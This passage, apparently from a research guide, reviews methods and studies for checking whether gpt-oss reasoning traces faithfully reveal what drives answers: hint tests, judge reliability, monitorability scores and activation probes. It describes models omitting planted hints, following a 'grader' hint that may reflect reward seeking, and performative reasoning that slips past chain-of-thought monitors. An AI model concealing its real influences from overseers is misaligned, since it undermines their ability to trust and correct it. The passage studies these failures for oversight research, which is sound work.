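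Expanding the weights to 16 bits does not change them, because 16-bit numbers can represent the 4-bit values and their scales exactly, though the calculations may still round differently. The main drawback is memory use. At 16 bits, the weights alone take about 234 GB for gpt-oss-120b, which requires at least three 80 GB GPUs, and about 42 GB for gpt-oss-20b. Converting to a different compressed format is riskier, since it rounds the weights again and produces a slightly different model. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored just 36.7% in the Artificial Analysis test.

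An expanded copy can be worth the memory if the study needs to change activations as well as read them. Ferraz and colleagues did not intervene on gpt-oss, partly because the 4-bit implementation did not expose the activations they would have had to modify. The choice of software also matters, because tools such as TransformerLens, which reimplement each model in a common form, can differ numerically from the original (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). NNsight avoids this by running the original code while giving access to its internals.

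### Recording activations and paying for storage

The easiest method is usually to generate the text first and record the activations in a second pass. The model can process all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel, and the activations are the same as during generation, apart from rounding. This method also works for traces from hosted models. Novita returns only text, so Boppana and colleagues must have run the text through a copy of the weights to get their activations. The second pass should use the original tokens where possible, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. It also needs the full prompt, including any system message the provider added.

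Storing the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b at two bytes per value takes 2,880 × 36 × 2 = 207,360 bytes per token across its 36 layers, or about 4.1 GB for a 20,000-token trace. With 24 layers, gpt-oss-20b needs about 2.8 GB. Running the smaller model 32 times on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems would produce roughly 2.7 TB at that length. The table gives the sizes of some smaller recordings for one 20,000-token trace from gpt-oss-120b.

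| What to save | Size for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 36 layers | 4.1 GB |
| Residual stream, every fourth layer | 1.0 GB |
| Router scores for all experts, all layers | 184 MB |
| One magnitude per attention head, two per layer | 95 MB |
| Chosen experts and their weights, all layers | 9 MB |
| Residual stream at one token, all layers | 0.2 MB |
| Token numbers only | 0.08 MB |

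Researchers should always save the token IDs, since everything else can be recomputed from them. What else to save depends on the research question. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) kept only magnitudes, one for the output of each attention head and two for the updates in each layer. These show when a component is active, but training an ordinary probe or steering the model also requires the direction of the activations.

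Full activation vectors take the least storage when saved at only a few token positions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of other models, recorded every fourth layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the response. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from the last few tokens of each model's chat template, including gpt-oss's, to predict whether the model would succeed. In gpt-oss, the whole trace comes between those tokens and the answer, so their activations can show what the model has computed before it reasons, but not how the reasoning changes it.

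Ferraz and colleagues recorded gpt-oss's activations at the point where it committed to an answer. When it named one option, they recorded at the letter of that option. When it proposed choosing at random between the two options, they recorded at the transition from the analysis channel to the final channel. An apparent link between an internal signal and the model's choices disappeared once they analyzed the two positions separately. Every saved vector should therefore be labeled with its exact token position.

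Activations from a few token positions may not be enough to study how a belief develops during reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, Boppana and colleagues could barely predict the final answer from single tokens, but they could predict it well by combining many. One solution is to record all activations for a small sample of traces, find the useful layers, and save only those layers for the remaining traces.

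### Activations in a mixture of experts

The residual stream is as easy to record in gpt-oss as in a dense model, but its contents are harder to trace to their source because the contributing experts change from token to token. A neuron inside an expert produces a value only when the router selects that expert. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert in gpt-oss-120b would process 4 of every 128 tokens, or about 625 in a 20,000-token trace. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, each would process 2,500. Studying one expert in the larger model therefore takes about four times as much text.

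Saving the router's output adds little overhead and helps with this problem. Ferraz and colleagues stored both the scores for all experts and the selection at 14 layers. The scores held more information about a game's payoffs than the selection did, which makes sense because the selection doesn't record how close the other experts came to being chosen. Neither result shows that routing caused the model's choice.

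Routing also complicates interventions. If a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, later routers may pick different experts, so part of any change in behavior could come from different weights processing the token. Even rounding can swap an expert if two router scores are nearly equal. Comparing the experts selected with and without the added vector shows how often the selection changes.

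Some evidence supports working with whole experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models, and that experts specialize in particular linguistic and semantic operations rather than broad subjects such as biology.

### Common faults

| Fault | Signs |
|---|---|
| Wrong template | Frequent format errors, calls to tools that do not exist, control tokens in the answer |
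| Effort setting ignored | Traces of similar length at low, medium and high |
| Truncated traces | No final message, many traces that end at exactly the same length |
| Mixed channels | An empty reasoning field, answers that begin with planning notes |
| Pooled effort levels | Separate clusters of trace lengths, results that change with the mix of runs |

Using the wrong template can make a model look weaker than it is. In *ReCUBE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gpt-oss-20b made about 25 format errors per task in a program called mini-SWE-agent and never used the special tools it had been given. The paper called the model fundamentally incompatible with the program. Mavrin built on the same program but changed it to read and write harmony messages directly, and supplied tools that the model had apparently been trained to use. gpt-oss-20b then solved 60.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench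 Verified at high effort, compared with the 60.7% that OpenAI reported. The earlier failures were evidently caused by how the program handled messages and tools.

Mavrin also found 860 calls to an undefined tool, apply_patch, in public logs from gpt-oss-120b. Defining the tool solved the problem, although the calls had looked like hallucinations. Anyone studying invented actions in traces should first rule out a missing tool definition as the cause.

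The prompt can also cause reasoning to be mixed into the answer channel. Boppana and colleagues gave gpt-oss a prompt, written for DeepSeek-R1, that asks the model to reason inside "think" tags. Because gpt-oss already has a channel for reasoning, this instruction might lead it to write a second explanation in its answer. A parser that looks for the tags would then extract that explanation instead of the trace.

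Truncation biases the sample because the longest traces go missing, and these often come from the hardest problems. Retrying can have the same effect. In Mavrin's high-effort runs, traces often overflowed the context window, and the program retried until the model finished. That is reasonable for measuring coding ability, but it would bias a study of reasoning toward shorter traces.

Pooling traces from different effort levels can make two batches from the same model look different. Suppose the model mentions a hint in 30% of traces at low effort and 70% at high effort. A batch with three low-effort traces for every high-effort one gives a rate of 40%, and the opposite mix gives 60%. A probe trained on pooled activations can likewise learn to detect the effort setting instead of the intended property.

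### What to report

Ferraz and colleagues offer a good model for record-keeping. For each run they stored the checkpoint, decoding rule, recorded layers, token limit, code version and file checksums, and for each response a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if the prompt does. A study of gpt-oss traces should also report:

- the reasoning effort, with results for each level
- the full prompt after conversion to harmony, including the date and any tools
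- temperature, top_p and the number of samples per prompt
- the provider and dates of sampling, or the software version and GPU for local runs
- the format of the expert weights during both sampling and recording
- the rule for separating channels and for removing past reasoning
- the number of truncated, unparseable and retried responses
- the token positions of all saved activations, and whether they come from generation or a second pass

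Publishing the token sequences as well would let others regenerate the activations. A thousand traces of 20,000 tokens each take up about 80 MB as tokens, compared with 4.1 TB for the full residual stream of gpt-oss-120b.

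## Testing whether a trace reports what changed the answer

A researcher with access to raw traces can check whether the traces mention what influenced the model. Those influences are normally unknown, so in the hint test the researcher plants one and then looks for it in the trace.

### The hint test step by step

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer. In a new conversation, the researcher asks it again with a cue toward one wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C and did not before, the case counts as influenced. A person or another language model then reads the trace of each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. The result is

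acknowledgment rate = influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the cue / all influenced cases

Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions. With the cue, 120 answers stay the same, 60 change to the option the cue favors, and 20 change to some other option. If the traces for 45 of those 60 answers acknowledge the cue, the rate is 45/60, or 75%, with the other 140 cases excluded.

Some of the 60 answers might have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this by sampling each question many times with and without the cue. Let p1 be the share of answers that pick the target option with the cue, and p0 the share without it. Then at least

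R = (p1 − p0) / p1

of the target answers given with the cue must owe something to it. Dividing the acknowledgment rate by R, and capping the result at 1, gives the corrected score. If the model picks the target 50% of the time with the cue and 10% without, R is 0.8. If 60% of the traces behind those target answers acknowledge the cue, the corrected score is 0.75. Bürger and colleagues leave out cases where p1 exceeds p0 by 0.08 or less, since a small difference is hard to measure and may only reflect a close call.

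### gpt-oss-120b among 12 open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) seems to be the largest hint study so far to include gpt-oss. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b. The 498 questions come from MMLU, which spans 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young asked each model every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all.

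Five of the six hints add text to the prompt. The sycophancy hint cites a Stanford professor, and the consistency hint tells the model that it chose the target option in a previous conversation. The metadata hint puts the target inside tags labeled as an answer key. The grader hint gives the letter that an automated grading system supposedly expects, and the unethical hint presents the letter as obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth hint only moves the target option to position A, which leaves no added text for a judge to look for, so Young left it out of the rates.

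Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the traces acknowledged the hint. By its judgments, gpt-oss-120b did so in 84.9% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, the second-highest rate of the 12 models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, at 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest, at 39.7%. The case counts below come from Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same runs with a slightly different filter.

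| Hint | Influenced cases, gpt-oss-120b | Acknowledged, gpt-oss-120b | Acknowledged, all 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 422 | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Metadata | 107 | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| Unethical | 193 | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Sycophancy | 71 | 45.6% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 26 at most | 16.7% | 35.5% |

gpt-oss-120b's overall rate is inflated because more than half of its influenced cases came from the grader hint, the one most often acknowledged in its traces. Across all 12 models, that hint accounted for 28% of influenced cases. With the same mix of hints as the whole study, gpt-oss-120b would score about 75%, still above the 69.7% rate for all models combined. If every hint counts equally, its average is 65.1% and it drops to fifth place.

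The consistency figure is too uncertain to rely on. It comes from at most 26 cases, so 16.7% could mean anything from one trace in six to four in 24.

gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer on about 85% of the questions when told that the grading key expected it, compared with 14% when a professor endorsed it. The model may have taken the grader hint as an instruction, or it may have been seeking reward, which other experiments test more directly. Either way, its traces explicitly described what it was doing.

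Young did not correct for answers that switched by chance, and ran each question only once without a hint. All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to hosting companies, at temperature 0 instead of the recommended 1. The published settings don't list a reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120b. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond without hints was 79.0%, between the 73.1% and 80.1% that OpenAI reports for medium and high effort, so the effort level can't be inferred from accuracy. Its traces had a median length of 951 tokens, the second-shortest of the 12 models, so a trace doesn't have to be long to mention the hint.

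### Traces and answers

Young also searched traces and answers separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". In gpt-oss-120b's influenced cases, 93.0% of the traces contained such a word, but none of the 819 answers did. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that gpt-oss-120b followed the system prompt, which told the models to give the final answer "as a single letter". In the paper's side-by-side example, gpt-oss-120b's whole answer is "B".

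DeepSeek-R1 had the same instruction and still mentioned the hint in 72.5% of its answers, but this difference may come from how strictly each model follows formatting instructions. Young's best evidence for deliberate omission is a gpt-oss trace containing a plan to leave "D is false" out of the final reasoning "to avoid confusion". That one line could equally be an attempt to write a clear answer. Asking for a letter and a short explanation would give the model room to mention the hint, so a rate of zero would be much stronger evidence of deliberate omission.

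### How reliable the judge is

An acknowledgment rate depends on the method used to classify the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases, 769 of them from gpt-oss-120b. A search for 38 fixed phrase patterns put gpt-oss-120b's rate at 78.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised the rate to 94.7%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, put it at 84.9%. gpt-oss-120b ranked sixth with the search alone, fifth with the panel added, and second with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet, although *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across classifiers.

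The classifiers disagree mostly about what counts as acknowledgment. Take a trace that reads, in effect, "The professor suggested B. After careful analysis, I also arrive at B." The phrase search counts this as acknowledgment because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet's instructions require the hint to be "load-bearing", meaning that the trace uses it as a reason for the answer. Sonnet therefore doesn't count a trace that mentions the hint but presents the answer as independently reached.

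Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa between Sonnet and the combined search and panel was 0.42 for grader hints and 0.06 for sycophancy hints. In 883 sycophancy cases, the combined method detected acknowledgment and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice.

This changes the meaning of gpt-oss-120b's 45.6% on sycophancy. The keyword search found "professor", "expert" or "authority" in at least 67 of its 71 sycophancy traces. The model nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often found no admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A monitor that only had to notice such a cue would do much better than 45.6%.

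Young had no human labels to show which classifier was closest to the truth. Even with human labels, overall agreement can make a poor classifier look good. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used gpt-oss-20b as the judge in their hint tests. It agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that did. Agreement can be high when most traces don't mention the hint, because a judge that marks every trace as not mentioning it will be right most of the time.

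For the same reasons, acknowledgment rates from different papers are hard to compare. An earlier Anthropic study reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young reported 74.8% using Sonnet as the judge. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and a broader standard of acknowledgment explain the gap. A sound comparison needs the same questions, hints and judge for every model.

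### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Most hint studies call the acknowledgment rate "faithfulness", a word that normally means how well a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that these are different. A trace has to leave things out because it condenses a large computation into a few paragraphs. If it omits the hint but describes other reasoning that contributed to the answer, they call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

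They support this with experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In one, they took traces that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. If the answer changed, the original trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for up to 60% of such traces from a small Llama model, but the share was much lower in other settings.

In another experiment, they sampled 128 traces per question. If n of them end in the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

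faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 4, this comes to 1 − 70/210, or about 67%, although only 20% of the traces mention the hint. For a professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. For metadata hints, extra attempts made little difference in the smaller models.

The measure must rise with k whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't, so an increase alone proves little. The flat results for metadata are more informative, because they suggest that traces rarely mention some influences, no matter how many attempts the model makes. Someone monitoring a model in use usually has only one trace for each action, so the rate for one attempt is still the relevant one.

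The strongest part of the case is a test of whether the trace carries the hint's influence. The researcher gives the model the original question without the hint, but with the trace it wrote when the hint was there. The effect of the trace is

P(hinted option | plain question, hinted trace) − P(hinted option | plain question, plain trace)

This value was above zero for the professor hint in all three smaller models, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The hint had evidently changed the reasoning, which then helped produce the answer.

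For gpt-oss, the objection mainly affects the low scores. The 16.7% on consistency hints doesn't distinguish traces that misdescribe the reasoning from traces that just leave something out. With local weights, a researcher could easily sample those questions 32 times at temperature 1, then put each hinted trace into the analysis channel after the plain question and measure how likely the hinted answer becomes. If the trace has no effect on the answer, the written reasoning may be performative. The researcher could also test for this by reading the answer from activations early in the trace.

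### Monitoring needs its own evidence

High scores also need careful interpretation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They define monitorability as a given monitor's ability to detect a given behavior better than a simple baseline on unseen cases. They tested DeepSeek-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B, not gpt-oss.

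In one experiment, the models analyzed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected the computation. But the monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, judged the analyses poorly even though it had the code, the trace and the reference answer. It graded 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, while always answering "correct" would have achieved 53%. The jury once unanimously approved an explanation of a buffer overflow that couldn't happen.

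The other experiment used an expert's endorsement as the hint. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers, but so did a rule that ignored the trace and looked only at the final answer. The traces mentioned the expert 73% of the time, but nobody could check whether they described the hint's effect accurately, because seven attempts to locate that effect inside the model failed.

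Li and colleagues recommend that papers list each step of their argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, Young's 84.9% supports the claim that gpt-oss-120b's traces usually present a planted hint as a reason when the model has switched to the hinted answer. It is an assumption that the answer depends on the rest of the trace. Young did not test whether a monitor could pick out the influenced answers, because the judge received only influenced cases and was told the kind of hint and that the model had changed its answer to match it. A monitor in real use would have none of this information, and would mostly read traces for answers that no hint had influenced.

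*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) runs a more direct test on 12 models, giving the monitor a mixture of cases from evaluations that Guan and colleagues designed for *Monitoring Monitorability*. The monitor reads the trace and some context but not the final answer, and predicts something about the model's behavior. When it predicts whether the answer has some property, its score is the geometric mean of the share of cases with the property that it catches and the share of cases without it that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% but clears only 40% scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and one that flags everything scores 0.

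A gpt-oss version would need traces without the influence, which are harder to find than they seem. Bürger and colleagues point out that a cue may have affected the reasoning even when the answer didn't move to the target, so those cases are unreliable negatives. Runs without any cue are safer negatives, but easier for a monitor to recognize.

### Legibility and coverage

Hint tests check for one planted influence. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure more broadly whether a person could follow the trace and reach the same result. They have a language model score the trace from 0 to 4 separately on legibility (whether the user can read and follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the final output).

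The scoring instructions include examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that gives a complete derivation in German for a question asked in English scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. Wrong turns don't lower the score as long as the trace includes the necessary steps.

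Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard problems. On easy problems, a model may reach the answer without writing anything, and the trace could be a justification added afterwards. They leave out wrong answers because a model that can't solve a problem can produce a muddled trace, so the score would reflect ability as well as openness. To check the scorer, they encoded some traces and deleted steps from others, and the scores fell as expected.

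Emmons and colleagues applied the test to gpt-oss-120b on problems from AIME, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, gpt-oss-120b got 99.71% for legibility and 96.71% for coverage. It ranked third of five models for legibility and fourth for coverage, but they consider the differences mostly negligible. Replacing the scorer with Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed the results.

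Each missing point lowers a trace's score by 25 percentage points, so a coverage average of 96.71% means that at most about 13% of the traces were missing any points. In those traces, the scorer found final solutions that the reasoning never mentioned or supported, and answers without a rigorous derivation. This is encouraging for researchers, since the note-like style of some gpt-oss traces doesn't seem to make them hard to follow.

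Even a trace that contains a complete argument for an answer can omit the cue that made the model settle on it. Bürger and colleagues found this on hard problems, where the model almost never gave the correct answer without a trace. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such correct answers, and the traces almost never reported this. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, so the rate may differ for gpt-oss. Applying the same method to gpt-oss would fill a gap in the evidence, because Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers and the coverage test didn't introduce any influence.

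### Hallucinated content in traces

OpenAI warns in its model card that gpt-oss traces "can contain hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the company's safety policies, because it did not restrict the traces. It therefore says developers should filter, moderate or summarize them before showing them to users.

The card reports hallucination rates for answers, but not how often traces contain false statements. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered incorrectly 78.2% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 91.4%, and o4-mini 75.0%. The questions are hard and the models had no internet access, so these rates are weak evidence about traces in mathematics. They do suggest that a fact recalled in a gpt-oss trace needs checking.

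False statements about the world and about the model's own reasoning need different checks. If a trace gives the wrong date for a battle, the model may still have used that date to reach its answer, in which case the trace accurately records a mistake. If the model claims in its trace to have verified a result, but the trace contains no verification, a reader could wrongly conclude that the hint played no part. The consistency hint can lead to another error of this kind because it describes a previous conversation that never took place, so a model that writes "I chose C last time" acknowledges the hint but makes a false statement.

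Researchers should therefore check what a trace claims about the model's actions against the prompt, the tool log and the rest of the trace.

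## Probing and steering activations during reasoning

A trace can mislead readers about when the model reached its answer, as well as about what influenced it. The model may have nearly settled on option B while the text still presents A, C and D as live possibilities. This is called performative reasoning, and readers can't reliably recognize it from the text alone. With the weights, researchers can try to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the trace, and can alter the activations to see whether the answer changes. On gpt-oss, prediction has worked fairly well, but altering the activations has so far had almost no effect on the answers.

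### How probes, steering and patching work

A linear probe makes a prediction from a single activation vector. Let h be the 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss's residual stream at one token and one layer. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 2,880 learned weights, b is a learned constant and p is the estimated probability of "yes". The researcher fits w and b on examples with known outcomes, without changing the language model, and then measures accuracy on held-out examples.

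A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations from cases where the model went on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new case scores higher the more closely its activations align with w. Studies often report the result as AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

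An attention probe combines all the tokens so far, which suits long traces better than reading one token at a time. In its simplest form it computes

a_s = e^(q · h_s) / Σ_r e^(q · h_r)

p = softmax(Σ_s a_s V h_s)

The learned vector q sets the weight a_s of each token s. The learned matrix V turns the weighted activations into one score per answer option, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With four options, a probe on gpt-oss has only 5 × 2,880 = 14,400 learned parameters, but it can pick out the few useful tokens among thousands.

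Probes only predict. To test whether a direction affects behavior, a researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Activation patching replaces activations instead. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation h at some layer and token, and inserts it at the same layer during a run on another prompt.

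### Three ways to read an answer early

Boppana and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, at high effort, with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Both models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU in which recall is often enough, and from GPQA-Diamond, where most questions take several steps of reasoning. The researchers then cut off each trace at different points, from very early to nearly complete, and tried to predict the model's final answer, correct or not, from the part before the cut.

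They did this in three ways. First, they trained an attention probe on traces from MMLU-Redux and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without further training. Second, they used forced answering, which means cutting off the trace, inserting text that makes the model answer at once, and comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Third, they gave the partial trace to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the option the model was heading for or reply "N/A". They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral.

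The probe and the forced answer use the model's activations, while the monitor uses only the text. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace in both models, and the monitor caught up later. Probes on most of gpt-oss's layers could predict the answer to some extent while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

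Two of R1's traces show the difference. One question is about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, and its prediction stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other is about Python 3. R1 began with the rules of Python 2 and wrote about the mismatch at step 38, and then the trace and the probe's prediction changed together.

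Forced answering can give stronger evidence than probing that the rest of a trace was unnecessary, because it tests whether the model gives the same answer without finishing the trace. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer.

### What the performativity figures measure

To put a number on the gap, Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the methods improve over the trace. They divide traces into 20 equal parts, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and calculate

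performativity = |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|

where each Δ is the slope of that method's accuracy, averaged over the trace. They repeat the calculation with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
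| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the trace and the monitor's from 35% to 95%. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and performativity is the difference, 0.45. The measure therefore mostly reflects how much of the probe's early lead the monitor makes up by the end, not the share of the text that is performative. If the monitor stayed 40 points behind throughout, performativity would be zero, even though the monitor could infer less from the text than in the first case.

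R1 and gpt-oss have about the same score for performative reasoning on the easy questions. On the hard ones, R1's score falls almost to zero, while gpt-oss's falls by about half. The gpt-oss result is evidence against generalizing from R1 that performative reasoning disappears once a question is hard enough.

Part of the gpt-oss gap may come from the probe. The probe trained on MMLU-Redux predicted gpt-oss's answers on GPQA-Diamond only 50.7% of the time, averaged over the trace, compared with 67.8% for R1. Further training on 19 GPQA questions barely helped. A probe that still misses the answer late in the trace has a flatter curve, which can raise the score without any performative reasoning because the measure ignores which method improves faster. But forced answering uses no trained probe and gives nearly the same contrast between the models, at 0.185 and 0.010, so poor transfer is unlikely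 to be the whole explanation.

The shorter traces of gpt-oss also complicate the comparison with R1. Boppana and colleagues count each paragraph as a step, so a trace with eight paragraphs leaves some of the 20 parts empty. The set of traces behind the accuracy figure therefore changes from point to point, which is why they smoothed the curves. Positions are also measured relative to trace length. An answer that becomes readable halfway through is 400 tokens early in an 800-token trace and 4,000 tokens early in an 8,000-token one, so the same score can correspond to far less surplus text in gpt-oss than in R1.

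Writing style could also matter, because the monitor had to wait for a clear cue such as "so this seems correct", and gpt-oss, which often writes in clipped notes, may settle on an option without one. Human readers could check this by marking where gpt-oss settles on an option in a sample of traces.

### Backtracking and confidence

If a model writes "wait" or "let me reconsider" when its answer is already fixed, those words are misleading. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step in which the model corrected itself, had a sudden realization or reconsidered. They then picked out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 124 of 514 gpt-oss traces and 215 of 522 R1 traces qualified.

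| Changes of course per 100 steps | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Changes of course were about twice as common in the less confident traces, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. But the gpt-oss figures don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. They were still more than half as common in gpt-oss's high-confidence traces as in its others, and more common there than even in R1's less confident traces. Difficulty probably also explains some of the difference between high- and low-confidence traces, since an easy question makes the probe confident and gives the model less to reconsider.

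Realizations were six times as common in gpt-oss's less confident traces as in its more confident ones, though rare in both. Reconsiderations, which made up most of the changes, were only 1.6 times as common. A "hmm" in a gpt-oss trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer was still undecided.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that neither the remark nor the change in the activations consistently comes first. They looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top prediction and checked the next ten steps for reconsideration. On MMLU-Redux, gpt-oss reconsidered within ten steps of 59% of the jumps, compared with 35% of stretches without a jump. On GPQA-Diamond the pattern reversed. They write in the main text that gpt-oss's remarks seem to precede the jumps on both sets of questions, but report both orders on MMLU-Redux in the appendix. The results also depend on the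 size of the jump and the number of steps, and ten steps can be most of a short gpt-oss trace.

### Savings from stopping early

A reliable probe could save computing power by ending the trace once its confidence is high enough and using its prediction as the answer. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, but it does not attribute these figures to either model. The detailed results are for R1 and differ from those in the abstract. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases, accuracy was 97% of the full-trace level.

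The paper reports its gpt-oss results only in plots. According to the captions, stopping at 90% confidence saved most of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a marginal loss of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was overconfident and the savings were smaller for the same loss of accuracy. The 80% and 30% figures are not results for gpt-oss.

### gpt-oss-20b before it starts to reason

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token before the chain of thought begins. They mainly studied five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which lack the special training of reasoning models. The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a statement about sports is plausible.

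Difference-of-means probes predicted these models' answers with AUCs of at least 0.988 on the anachronism and social-norm tasks, and 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction, where a chain of thought improved accuracy most. Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that supported the new one. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then called an implausible sentence plausible.

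In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-20b. The probes' AUC was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering had a negligible effect compared with adding a random vector orthogonal to the probe's direction and with the same norm. They suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answer in the trace, so changing an early leaning has little effect.

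In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict whether models would call a tool when given a request and a set of tools. In gpt-oss-20b, the prediction was strong before the first reasoning token at both medium and high effort. It weakened early in the trace and recovered towards the end. Early and final predictions agreed less often in gpt-oss-20b than in the study's two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, so reasoning may have changed more of gpt-oss-20b's decisions.

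Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer gpt-oss-20b, because they thought a mixture-of-experts model needed a different technique. On the other two models, which are also reasoning models, steering reversed up to 79% of decisions, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning switched on. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering induced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't prevent it from being steered. The failure on gpt-oss-20b may be due more to its architecture, the task or the strength of the steering.

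### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Boppana and colleagues find that gpt-oss often has its answer from the start, whereas Cox and colleagues suspect that it works out the answer as it writes. Their experiments share little besides the model family.

| | Boppana and colleagues | Cox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| Probe | Attention probe | Difference of means |
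| Tokens | All tokens so far | The last token before the trace |
| Questions | Four-option knowledge and science questions | Four yes-or-no tasks |
| Intervention | Cutting the trace short | Steering |

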